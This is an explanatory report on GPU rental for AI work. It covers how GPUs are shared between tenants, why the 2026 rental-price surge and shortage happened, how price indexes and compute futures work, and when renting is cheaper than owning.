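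Even so, a GPU can handle more work when it is split into slices than when programs take turns. NVIDIA tested a voice assistant made of three AI models on its older A100 GPUs. The language model had its own GPU, while the speech recognition and speech production models shared another. With 50 simulated users, the system handled about 1.00 request a second per GPU when MIG split the shared GPU, and 0.76 when the two speech models took turns. Producing speech was slightly faster with turns, at 145 milliseconds against 168, probably because a program can use the whole GPU during its turn. This was a single test by NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, so the size of the advantage may differ for other work.

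MIG does not suit every customer. According to NVIDIA's guide, an A100 in MIG mode cannot run 3D graphics software, so it cannot display a digital twin as a 3D scene. A slice of a newer GPU may also be more than a small job needs. NVIDIA says the smallest standard slice of a B300 has about 35 gigabytes of memory. Some smaller GPUs let virtual machines take turns within a slice, and NVIDIA's *Scaling the AI-Ready Data Center* gives an example with only 4 gigabytes.

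### Containers on one host

Containers that share a server share its operating system, and normally its GPU driver too, even if each container has a GPU to itself. This causes security problems and can also leave a tenant with the wrong driver version. In Red Hat's example, one tenant needs version 560 for a new feature and another needs version 550 for compatibility. Separate virtual machines avoid the conflict.

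Several containers can also take turns on one GPU. This is the cheapest kind of sharing, but it isolates the containers least. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that this method provides no memory or fault isolation. Google Cloud, however, says that software keeps each program's memory addresses separate. It agrees that nothing limits how much memory each container takes, so one container can leave too little for the rest.

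The division of time can also be unfair, because the GPU gives an equal share to every program rather than to every container. A container running three busy programs would get about three-quarters of the time, and another on the same GPU running one would get a quarter.

NVIDIA also offers a Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets programs from different containers run on the GPU at the same time. Schieffer and colleagues consider it unsuitable for sharing a GPU between users, because a fatal error in one program also stops the others.

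Containers are much safer when they all belong to the same customer. NVIDIA recommends that cloud providers assign each virtual machine to a single customer, who can run many containers inside it. The hypervisor then separates customers from one another, and the weaker container boundary only separates one customer's programs.

The table shows what a tenant shares with other tenants under each method.

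| Method | GPU memory | GPU cache | GPU cores | Driver | Host operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Passthrough to a virtual machine | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Shared host, but each tenant has its own operating system on top |
| Time-sliced virtual GPU | Fixed part for each tenant | Shared | Shared in turns | Own driver, but a shared manager on the host | Shared host, but each tenant has its own operating system on top |
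| MIG slice | Separate | Separate | Separate | At least partly shared | Shared; a virtual machine adds a separate operating system |
| Containers taking turns | Shared, with no limit | Shared | Shared in turns | Shared | Shared |

### GPUs that switch off between requests

A customer who rents any of these by the hour still pays for idle time. Serverless GPUs are meant to solve this. The customer gives the provider a program, and the provider runs it only when a request comes in. When requests stop, the provider waits briefly, then shuts the program down and gives the GPU to someone else. The customer typically pays by the second, and pays nothing while the program is off. Serverless is a way of selling GPU time, so the hardware may be a whole GPU or part of one.

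The disadvantage is the cold start, the delay when a request arrives while the program is not running. The provider has to find a free GPU, fetch and start the container, and load the AI model into GPU memory. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. If the storage system delivers 2 gigabytes a second, loading the weights alone takes eight seconds, even if the model then answers in one second.

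Providers can shorten the delay by keeping copies of the model close to the GPU. They can also keep the program running between requests, but then someone has to pay for the idle GPU again. Serverless GPUs therefore suit occasional work that can wait, such as recalculating a maintenance schedule with a digital twin every night. They are a poor choice for a twin that has to react to a machine within a second, unless the customer pays to keep the program running.

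### Why spare GPUs do not add up to a cluster

All these methods help a provider sell small amounts of spare capacity. Large AI training jobs need many GPUs that can exchange data quickly, which scattered spare GPUs cannot do.

In the simplest kind of training on many GPUs, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the GPUs have to average the corrections they have calculated, so that all the copies stay the same. A common method arranges the GPUs in a ring. If there are N GPUs and the corrections take up S gigabytes, each GPU sends this much data per step:

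2 × S × (N − 1) ÷ N

For a model with 3 billion weights and two bytes per correction, S is 6 gigabytes, so each GPU sends almost 12 gigabytes when there are many GPUs. Akash Network says NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, runs at 900 gigabytes a second on an H100, or 450 in each direction. The exchange takes about 0.03 seconds at that speed and nearly ten seconds over an ordinary 10-gigabit office or data-centre network.

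If the calculations in each step take one second and the exchange comes afterwards, GPUs on the slow network spend about 90% of their time waiting. Engineers can reduce this waiting by overlapping the calculations with the exchange or by exchanging corrections less often, but it is hard to eliminate completely.

Larger models do not fit on one GPU. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the GPU also stores corrections to the weights and some running averages. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1,120 gigabytes, or at least fourteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The GPUs hold different pieces of the model and have to exchange results many times in each training step. If one fails, the others usually have to stop.

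The scheduler has to consider where the GPUs are as well as how many are free. Red Hat describes a server in which GPUs 0 to 3 share one set of fast links and GPUs 4 to 7 share another. A scheduler that ignores this might give a customer GPUs 1 and 5, which can exchange data only slowly. Similarly, across a data centre, a provider might have 64 idle GPUs spread over 40 servers and still have to turn away a customer who wants a 64-GPU cluster. MIG slices can't replace linked GPUs because, according to NVIDIA's guide, GPUs in MIG mode can't transfer data directly to each other.

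Spare GPUs work well for jobs that divide into independent pieces. An engineer testing 200 versions of a pump, where each simulation fits on one GPU, can run the simulations on any 200 GPUs at once, or on 20 GPUs in ten rounds.

### The methods compared

The costs below are relative, and assume the same model of GPU.

| Method | Cost to the customer | Speed | Smallest rentable unit | Strength of separation |
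|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Highest | Full | One server, often with eight GPUs | Strongest |
| Passthrough to a virtual machine | High | 96–100% of bare metal when well set up | One GPU | Strong |
| MIG slice | Medium | Mostly steady, but limited to the slice | About a seventh of a GPU | Good, but weaker than a whole GPU |
| Time-sliced virtual GPU | Low | Depends on the neighbours and the sharing policy | A few gigabytes of memory and a share of the time | Moderate |
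| Containers taking turns | Lowest | Unpredictable when neighbours are busy | No fixed minimum | Weak |
| Serverless | Low for occasional use, high for constant use | Delay at the start, then the speed of the hardware underneath | Seconds of GPU time | Depends on the method underneath |

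## What does it cost to rent a GPU, and why did prices rise in 2026?

In November 2026 the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.92 an hour, and a newer B200 cost about twice as much. Many customers pay less by signing a contract, accepting interruptions or using a cheaper provider. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose by more than a third between October 2025 and March 2026, mainly because demand for AI computing grew faster than the supply of GPUs.

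### Ways to rent

On-demand rental is the most flexible option. The customer pays a listed hourly price, starts when a GPU is available and can stop at any time. With a reserved GPU, the customer commits to a fixed term and pays for every hour, even when the GPU is idle. Spot rental is usually cheapest, but the provider can take the GPU back for another customer.

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compares the prices that providers post online. In early November the median reserved price of an H100 was $3.26 an hour, 17% below the median on-demand price. At those prices, reserving saves money only if a customer needs the GPU for more than 83% of the hours in the term. The discount at any one provider may differ, because the two medians come from different groups of providers and the reserved figure mixes contracts of different lengths.

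The typical spot discount was about 46% for the group of GPUs that includes the H100. A program that saves its progress regularly can continue on another GPU after an interruption and lose only the work since the last save. At that discount, spot rental is cheaper unless interruptions add more than about 85% to the running time. It suits a batch of simulations much better than a service that has to stay available.

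Spot prices can also rise steeply in a shortage. In early 2026, customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for spot B200s, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data-centre industries. The median advertised on-demand price of a B200 the following November was only $7.99 an hour.

Most GPU rentals by value are under negotiated contracts, which commonly last between three months and three years, though providers usually want at least one year. Contracts of a year or more typically require the customer to pay 25% in advance, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, eight H100s cost about $165,000 for a year, so the customer would pay about $41,000 at the start. The advance helps the provider pay for its servers, but the customer may lose it if the provider goes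 bankrupt. The customer also has to keep paying the agreed price even if the market price falls.

The largest contracts, mostly with AI labs, cover whole clusters for four or five years. A typical cluster draws 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs. Renting 24,000 GPUs for five years comes to about 1.05 billion GPU-hours, so a price difference of ten cents per GPU-hour changes the total cost by about $105 million. The lab often helps design the cluster, including its storage and network.

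A long contract also helps a neocloud borrow, because the neocloud can show lenders that it has a customer for the whole life of the loan. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and resells the computing to an AI lab. Lenders trust the hyperscaler to pay, so the neocloud gets a lower interest rate, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue.

### Why posted prices stay flat and then jump

Suppose a provider has 1,000 GPUs, charges $2.50 an hour for each on demand, and has customers using 700 of them. Demand can grow by 40% before the provider comes close to running out, and the price need not change until then. Once nearly every GPU is busy, the provider has to turn customers away, and it can raise the price to $3.00 without leaving many GPUs idle. If too many are idle, it can lower the price to attract customers.

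SemiAnalysis finds that providers change on-demand prices only occasionally, so a chart of one provider's prices shows long flat stretches with sudden jumps between them. Utilisation changes earlier and more smoothly, so it is a better early sign of a shortage.

Customers who watched only the posted prices would have had no warning that on-demand H100s were about to sell out. SemiAnalysis recorded the same price range, $2.20 to $3.00, every month from October 2025 to January 2026, then marked the GPUs as sold out in February.

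Customers made the shortage worse by keeping their on-demand GPUs, because they might not have been able to rent them again. Some of those GPUs may have been doing little work, so a provider can be sold out even when its GPUs are not fully used.

Providers rarely publish their utilisation, so customers have to judge it from other signs, such as how many providers can fill an order. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Another sign is the share of online listings that providers mark as available, which Sarı put at 30% for the H100 and 15% for the B200 in November 2026. This is weaker evidence because some listings do not give their stock status and one listing may stand for a single GPU or for thousands.

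### From the 2023 shortage to the 2026 shortage

The table shows selected H100 prices per GPU-hour from SemiAnalysis. The composite index averages prices, mainly from cloud platforms and marketplaces. The ranges for on-demand rental and one-year contracts exclude the cheapest 25% and most expensive 25% of prices.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | Not given | $2.65–3.30 |
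| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | Not given | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

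H100s were scarce and expensive in 2023. Providers then installed many more GPUs and competed to rent them out before newer chips arrived. The composite index fell by 58% between the second half of 2023 and July 2025. One-year contract prices fell less, by about 43% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, measured at the midpoint of each range.

Demand for H100s held up in late 2025, and contract prices began to rise in January 2026. Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as NVIDIA's more efficient Blackwell GPUs arrived.

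SemiAnalysis gives the one-year price as $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of 38%. These figures match the midpoints of the ranges in the table. The rise reversed roughly half of the earlier fall, returning the price to about its level in the second quarter of 2024, still well below the 2023 level.

SemiAnalysis' article describes a steeper rise than the company's own index shows. According to the article, one-year prices passed $2.00 by late January and rose 15–20% in February, and SemiAnalysis expected another 15–20% in March. Together, those increases would have brought the price to at least $2.65, but the index's midpoint for April was $2.40. The article may reflect the most urgent deals, or the March increase may have been smaller than expected.

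### What caused the rise?

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents and media generation, expensive memory and delayed supply.

H100 rental prices rose even though Blackwell GPUs were entering the market, which is good evidence that demand was growing very quickly.

An AI agent can use far more computing than a chatbot answering a question, because it works through a task in many steps and often calls a model at each one. SemiAnalysis points to Anthropic, maker of the coding agent Claude Code, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion within about a quarter. Growth that fast almost certainly requires much more computing, though revenue is only a rough guide to GPU use and Anthropic also runs its models on chips from Google and Amazon.

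The evidence that media generation raised GPU rental prices is weaker. SemiAnalysis names two popular products, the video generator Seedance and Google's image generator Nano Banana, but does not estimate how many GPUs they use. Google runs its own models largely on its own chips, so Nano Banana probably affected rental prices only indirectly.

SemiAnalysis also mentions that AI companies were spending newly raised money on GPUs. This demand depends on investors as well as paying users, so it could fall quickly if investors became more cautious.

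Expensive memory cannot explain the rise in rental prices by itself. A provider that bought an H100 in 2023 has already paid for its memory, so the GPU costs no more to run when memory prices go up. But if providers respond to higher memory prices by buying fewer new servers, customers have to compete for the GPUs already running.

SemiAnalysis says higher memory prices contributed to the rise in GPU rents. It estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. It says server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some providers delayed or abandoned purchases. Memory prices surged in January and contract rents rose sharply in February, which is consistent with this account.

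We don't have an estimate of how many GPUs these decisions delayed. NVIDIA's quarterly revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, which suggests the total supply of GPUs was still growing fast. The delays therefore probably made the shortage worse but weren't its main cause.

AI labs also kept older GPUs off the market by renewing their contracts. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and some renewals ran for four years. These renewals support the longer estimates of a GPU's useful life, at least during a shortage.

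SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps AI labs find GPUs to rent, so it has a commercial interest in the market it describes. In the spring, it predicted that rents were more likely to rise than fall. Some later evidence is consistent with that prediction. One index of completed H100 rentals rose 4.6% in the month to mid-October.

### What do GPUs cost in late 2026?

Sarı found median on-demand prices for November 2026 of $3.92 for the H100, $4.61 for the H200, $7.99 for the B200 and $9.32 for the B300. The data covers only the first days of the month and leaves out negotiated contracts, which account for most of the market.

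Prices for the same GPU vary widely between providers. On 5 November, on-demand H200 listings ranged from $2.09 an hour at Beam to $13.78 on Microsoft's cloud. Some of that difference pays for better networking, more memory or more support, and the cheapest listing may not have been in stock. Still, comparing providers may save a customer more than waiting for the market price to fall.

Other sources give lower figures. In mid-November, SemiAnalysis listed composite prices of $2.82 for the H100 and $3.68 for the B200, the latter less than half of Sarı's B200 price. Several entries in the same table were dated April, so the B200 figure may have been out of date.

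### Why do price indexes disagree?

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures of H100 rental prices in mid-October. An index of completed rentals was at $2.74 an hour, while the provisional median of advertised prices was $3.53, or 29% higher. The article describes how both measures work but doesn't name them.

The first index covers only neoclouds, which often charge less than hyperscalers, and gives larger rentals more weight. The second takes the median of 36 listings from 34 providers, so a small company can count as much as a very large one. These listings are asking prices, which stay in the sample even if no customer pays them.

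The typical price of a GPU depends heavily on how it is calculated. Suppose one provider rents out 900 GPUs at $2.50 an hour, and two others rent out 50 each at $4.00 and $6.00. The median listing is $4.00, but the average GPU rents for $2.75. A new customer comparing websites will see prices closer to the median, while the average better reflects what customers are paying.

The main H100 measures differ as follows.

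| Measure | What it records | Sample | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis one-year price | Survey of negotiated contracts | More than 100 providers, buyers and sellers | $2.10–2.70 (April 2026) |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Market prices combined with survey data | Hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces | $2.82 (shown in November 2026) |
| Transaction index in EconoTimes | Completed rentals, with more weight for larger ones | Neoclouds only | $2.74 (16 October 2026) |
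| Advertised series in EconoTimes | On-demand listings | 36 listings from 34 providers | $3.53 (12–18 October 2026) |
| Sarı | On-demand listings | 75 providers across 17 GPU models | $3.92 (November 2026) |

The samples in the last two rows may contain different providers, so the difference between $3.53 and $3.92 doesn't show that prices rose in those few weeks.

The disagreement can also hide a change in the market. SemiAnalysis' one-year price rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, but its composite index fell slightly, from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite gives hyperscalers extra weight, excludes sudden large changes and reuses a provider's last price for a while if a new one is missing. These rules reduce errors but probably also make the index slower to react. An earlier version of SemiAnalysis' table labels the same figures "Spot Selected Index", which suggests they originally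 contained little or no contract data.

Whether older chips became more expensive depends on the chips and dates compared. Sarı found that the median rental price of GPUs released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, rose 19%, from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The median for GPUs from before 2020 fell 40%, from $1.77 to $1.06. The 38% rise reported by SemiAnalysis covers only the H100 and starts from its lowest price. The same one-year rental price rose about 20% from the end of 2024 to April 2026.

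Sarı also reports that the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45 over those two years, but these figures are a poor guide to the price of any single GPU. Two of the four chips in the group, the B300 and the RTX 5090, were not yet out in October 2024. The $5.45 is the midpoint between the B200 at $7.99 and AMD's MI300X at $2.92, and no GPU in the group rents for close to that amount.

### Futures on GPU rental prices

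Customers who fear another price rise can sign a long contract, but that commits them to one provider and a particular GPU. Futures contracts, which trade on an exchange and fix a price today for a later date, could protect them against higher prices without that commitment.

CME Group, an American exchange company, announced two such contracts in *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), one for the H100 and one for the B200. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU running for an average month, and traders could buy them for any of the next 36 months. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, an H100 contract would be worth about $2,000. The contracts settle in cash, so sellers don't have to provide GPUs.

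Suppose an engineering firm expects to rent eight H100s for a month next summer and buys eight futures contracts at $2.74 per GPU-hour. If the price rises to $3.24, the firm pays about $2,920 more in rent but gains the same amount on its futures. If the price falls to $2.24, it saves that amount on rent and loses it on the futures. A provider worried about falling rents could sell the same contracts.

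CME's futures would protect a firm only if its own rent moves with the index. They would follow on-demand prices at neoclouds, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. A firm that rents from Microsoft, or has to renew a one-year contract, might see its costs rise while the index stays flat. Contract prices and SemiAnalysis' composite index diverged in this way in early 2026, although CME plans to use a different index, from the data company Silicon Data.

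The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, has to consider whether someone could manipulate the index, because exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The CFTC noted in *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that most of the market's value lies in private deals, that a few large companies may have significant power over prices, and that providers themselves set the posted rates behind some indexes.

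A provider that had sold futures could, for example, lower its posted price when it had no GPUs left to rent. It would lose no rent, but the lower price could pull down the index and make its futures more profitable. For a trader with 10,000 contracts, each one-cent change in the index is worth $73,000. An index of completed rentals would be harder to manipulate this way, because somebody would have to rent GPUs at the lower price.

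Don Wilson, who runs the trading firm DRW, argues that Silicon Data's indexes are robust because they use data from many neoclouds and from Compute Exchange, a GPU marketplace. He called the delay a mistake, according to Kutler (2026) in *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*. But Wilson co-founded Compute Exchange, and both DRW and CME's investment arm have put money into Silicon Data. Ty Greenberg, a co-founder of the compliance company Caffrey.AI, is more doubtful. He points out that computing differs by chip, region, provider and contract length, and that no law requires companies to report what they pay.

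CME planned to begin trading compute futures on 5 October 2026, subject to the CFTC's review. In August the CFTC opened a 60-day public consultation, which did not in itself postpone the launch, according to Chmiel (2026) in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*. But CME did not get approval in time, as Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already questioned why the review was taking so long when Kalshi, a prediction-market company, was offering a similar product, according to Bautzer (2026) in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*.

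On 23 October, Duffy was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). By the end of the month, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its consultation (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

A separate CFTC review of two GPU rental futures, probably CME's, was due to run until 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). Its outcome is unclear. As of 18 November, other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking permission to list their own contracts, according to Srinivasan's *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (2026).

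## When is renting cheaper than owning?

Renting a GPU on demand is usually cheaper than owning one unless it would be busy for more than about half the year. The exact threshold depends on the rent, the purchase price and how many years the GPU stays useful.

### The break-even point

An owner's yearly cost is mostly fixed, while an on-demand customer pays only for the hours rented. The two pay the same amount at this level of use:

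Break-even utilisation = yearly cost of ownership ÷ (8,760 × hourly rent)

The illustrative $40,000 GPU costs $13,000 a year to own. Renting one at $2 an hour would cost $17,520 for a full year, so buying is cheaper for anyone who needs the GPU more than 74% of the time ($13,000 ÷ $17,520), or about 125 hours a week. At $3 an hour, the break-even point falls to about 49%, or 83 hours a week.

The table also shows what happens if the buyer pays 6.4% interest or the GPU stays useful for only three years.

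| Hourly rent | Five-year life, no interest | Five-year life, with interest | Three-year life, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 74% | 83% | Renting is always cheaper |
| $3.00 | 49% | 56% | 76% |
| $3.92 | 38% | 43% | 58% |
| $7.00 | 21% | 24% | 33% |

The choice of provider can matter as much as any of these assumptions. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI systems for scientific research, lists H100 rental prices in September 2026 of about $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist clouds and $7 to $11 at hyperscalers. A firm that compares the cost of owning only with hyperscaler prices might therefore buy a GPU that it could have rented for less from a specialist cloud.

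Many businesses probably use their GPUs too little to justify buying them. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) gives 15–40% as a plausible utilisation for business AI systems because requests come in bursts, though this range is assumed, not measured. At those levels, each useful hour on the illustrative GPU would cost its owner between $3.71 and $9.89.

### Reserved contracts

Reserved customers pay for idle hours, as owners do, so utilisation doesn't affect the comparison. Reserving is cheaper if a year at the reserved price costs less than a year of ownership.

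A reserved H100 costs about $20,600 a year at $2.35 an hour, the one-year contract price in March 2026. Owning the illustrative GPU costs $14,600 a year with interest if it lasts five years, which is cheaper than renting at any level of use. If it lasts only three years, owning costs about $20,100 a year, only slightly cheaper than renting.

In October 2025 the contract price was $1.70 an hour, or $14,900 a year, so even an owner who kept the GPU for five years would have saved almost nothing. After the price rise of early 2026, a renter paying $2.35 an hour spends about $6,000 a year more than that owner. But the renter can leave after a year, while an owner who wanted to stop then would have to sell a used GPU.

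### What the simple sum leaves out

Cloud customers also pay to store their data. AWS lists a price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month for the first 50 terabytes, so 10 terabytes cost about $230 a month. Uploading data is free, but moving it out to the internet costs 9 cents per gigabyte for the first 10 terabytes each month, according to CloudZero, which sells cloud cost management software. Downloading 10 terabytes would cost about $900, the same as 300 GPU-hours at $3 each. An owner avoids this charge but has to buy and maintain disks.

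Transfer charges are modest for most customers who leave a provider once. In *Appendix M* of its cloud investigation, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority estimated that the average customer would pay less than 10% of one year's cloud spending to move all its data out. The smallest customers would generally pay a larger share. Since 2024, all three big hyperscalers have waived the fee for customers who leave, according to *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. An EU ban on switching charges takes effect on 12 January 2027, according to Arcep's *Freedom of choice in cloud services for enterprise customers*.

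These measures help customers less if they keep using the cloud and regularly move data out of it. *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that EU law still lets providers charge for transfers between services that a customer uses in parallel. Google does not charge for such transfers between clouds, according to Computer Weekly.

Staff can cost a small owner more than electricity and repairs combined. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) assumes that an engineer costs $200,000 a year. If eight GPUs take up a quarter of one engineer's time, that adds $6,250 a year per GPU and raises the break-even utilization, at a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, from 49% to 73%. Five engineers looking after 1,000 GPUs would add only $1,000 a year per GPU. Renters also need technical staff to set up software and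 help users, so only the extra work of running the hardware should be counted as a cost of owning.

Small owners also have more trouble with breakdowns. Nanos and colleagues assume one failure or interruption for every 25,000 GPU-hours at a well-run provider, which would mean about three a year for a busy eight-GPU server. Experienced providers keep 2–6% of their servers as spares. Someone who owns a single server would have to buy a whole second one to have a spare, and otherwise has to wait for the repair or rent a replacement.

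Renters can still bear the cost of failures, because they may keep paying while a job restarts. In one example, a single training job uses 4,096 GPUs and all providers charge $4 per GPU-hour. A typical second-tier neocloud still costs 15% more than a top-tier one over three years, mainly because of lost computing time, extra engineering work and storage. For small jobs that each run on one server, the difference is less than 1%.

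Idle time between jobs raises the renter's costs as well. Someone who rents a GPU for ten hours at $3 an hour and uses it for seven pays $4.29 per useful hour. An owner with the same usage has already paid for the three idle hours, so the break-even point, counted in useful hours, falls from 49% to 35%.

New, faster chips are a risk for owners and for customers with long contracts. In SemiAnalysis' *AI value capture*, the best setup of NVIDIA's newer GB300 system produces about 17 times as much output as the best H100 setup when running a large AI model. For that work, a GB300 would be the better deal even at ten times the H100's rent. H100s still rent for almost $4 an hour, which suggests that many customers either can't get the newer system or have work that gains much less from it.

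On-demand renters can switch to the newer chip, but they are not protected from price increases. The hosting company Cantech, in *Why GPU Cloud Pricing Is So Confusing in 2026* (2026), reports that the neocloud Verda raised its H100 price from $2.29 to $3.25 an hour in early 2026. For a customer using the illustrative GPU for 55% of the year, that increase would have made renting more expensive than buying. Renters may also be unable to get a GPU at all, as on-demand H100s sold out that February.

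### What published comparisons found

Universities and public laboratories have mostly found that owning is cheaper for steady work. In a University of Florida guide, *Building University Technological Infrastructure to Support AI*, Wise (2026) estimates that campus hardware in constant use typically costs a third to a half as much as equivalent cloud services. Wise does not give the underlying prices, but the ratio is plausible. The illustrative GPU costs $1.48 an hour to own at full use, which is half of a $2.97 hourly rent and a third of a $4.45 one.

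Older studies reached the same conclusion for work that suits a shared computing cluster. Misawa, Hollowell and colleagues found in *Financial Case Study on the Use of Cloud Resources in HEP Computing* that owning was cheapest for most particle physics computing. But *CHEP 2023 Cloud Comparison* (2023), a slide presentation on the same question, assumes 100% utilisation and a data centre that draws several megawatts, and few engineering firms have either.

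The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* estimates that the 810,100 GPU-hours its cluster had supplied in the year to date would have cost $2.7 million at public on-demand cloud prices, or about $3.33 per GPU-hour. The university warns that the comparison is incomplete because it leaves out the cluster's staff, power and building costs, as well as the discounts a large cloud customer would get.

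In a more detailed estimate, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of owning a system with eight B300 GPUs at $1.013 million, including power, cooling and maintenance. That is about $25,300 per GPU each year, or $2.89 an hour at full use. At November's median on-demand rent of $9.32 an hour, owning a B300 would be cheaper above about 31% utilisation. At a rent of $5 an hour, the threshold would be 58%.

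*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) compares owning GPUs with paying an AI company for each piece of text its model processes. It assumes that a firm runs its GPUs at full speed for 160 hours a month, about 22% of the time. Under that assumption, a $15,000 A100 running a medium-sized open model would pay for itself in 2.3 to 17.8 months, depending on which commercial service it replaced. The calculation includes only the cost of the GPU and its electricity, so real payback times would be longer.

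Their result is of little use for deciding whether to rent or buy a GPU. Renting an A100 for 160 hours a month would cost $256 at $1.60 an hour, roughly the median rent for GPUs of its generation. Compared with renting, buying the same A100 would take about five years to pay for itself, or just over a year if it ran around the clock. A firm that saves money by leaving a commercial AI service can therefore save more by renting the GPU than by buying it.

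*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) shows how much idle hours affect the cost of owning GPUs. At the electronics company Pegatron, one developer used a commercial AI coding service for 28 days, then an open model on four of the company's own Blackwell GPUs for another 28. Counting the developer's time, the company's GPUs cost 40% less than the service if other users shared them, but 44% more if they were reserved for this one developer. The open model's code also needed more repairs than the service's.

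| Comparison | Hardware | Assumed use | Prices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Campus hardware, model not given | Constant | Not given | Owning costs a third to a half as much as cloud |
| *The Reasoning Tax*, set against November 2026 rents | Eight B300s | Constant over five years | $1.013 million to own, $9.32 an hour to rent | Owning is cheaper above about 31% use |
| Pan and colleagues | One A100 | 160 hours a month at full speed | $15,000 to buy, compared with AI service charges | Owner breaks even in 2.3–17.8 months |
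| Peng and colleagues | Four Blackwell GPUs | One developer, with the GPUs shared or reserved | Taiwanese operating costs, compared with AI service charges | Owning costs 40% less if shared, 44% more if reserved |

The price changes of 2026 generally favour owners and do not overturn these results. One-year H100 rents rose 38%, while a 15% rise in hardware prices would add only about 9% to the illustrative GPU's yearly cost, because running costs stay the same. Even if the whole cost of the B300 system rose by 15%, its break-even point would move only from 31% to 36%.

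Pan and colleagues also assumed that a $2,000 gaming GPU could run small models and would pay for itself within about three months. A security consultant told ITPro in 2026 that the price of a flagship card had nearly doubled. That increase would extend the payback period to about six months at most, which is still short.

### Three worked cases

An engineering team that needs eight H100s for one week would use 1,344 GPU-hours, which cost about $5,300 at $3.92 each. Downloading two terabytes of results adds about $180. If owning costs the illustrative $13,000 a year per GPU, renting is cheaper unless the team repeats the experiment about 20 times a year.

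The team should still allow for delays and book ahead if it can. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (Sochat and Milroy, 2025) lists AWS's price for a server with eight H100s as $55 to $92 an hour on demand, or $31.46 an hour if the customer reserves a block of time in advance. It also describes a test in which a cloud charged $4,000 while the researchers waited for machines that never arrived. *Usability Evaluation of Cloud for HPC Applications* (2025) reports spending between $26,000 and $32,000 on each of three clouds, and being unable to run the planned GPU tests on one of AWS's services.

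The second case is an AI assistant that a company's staff use only during working hours. *AquiLLM* estimates that renting one H100 for 176 hours a month costs $350 to $620 at a specialist cloud and $1,230 to $1,940 at a hyperscaler. The illustrative GPU costs about $1,080 a month to own. Renting from a specialist is much cheaper than owning if the company can switch the GPU off every evening and get another one every morning.

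In a shortage, the company might not get a GPU. If it has to keep the GPU overnight to be sure of having it the next day, the specialist's bill rises to between $1,460 and $2,560 a month, and owning becomes cheaper. A reserved contract would avoid the uncertainty, but the company would still pay for nights and weekends.

The third case is eight GPUs that run an AI model day and night to answer requests. Renting them for a year costs about $275,000 on demand, or $165,000 on a reserved contract at $2.35 per GPU-hour. Owning them costs $117,000 a year with interest, which is $48,000 less than the reserved contract. That saving would cover about a quarter of the cost of employing an engineer. A company that already has a machine room and suitable staff should probably buy, but one that would have to hire somebody should probably choose the reserved contract. With 200 GPUs, the saving would be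 about $1.2 million a year, enough to employ several engineers.

### Owning the steady load and renting the peaks

Many organisations have both kinds of demand, and they can own some GPUs and rent the rest. The break-even formula then applies to each GPU separately. The first GPU a company buys may be busy all year, while the tenth might be used only on weekday afternoons. The company should keep buying until the next GPU would be busy for less than the break-even share of the year.

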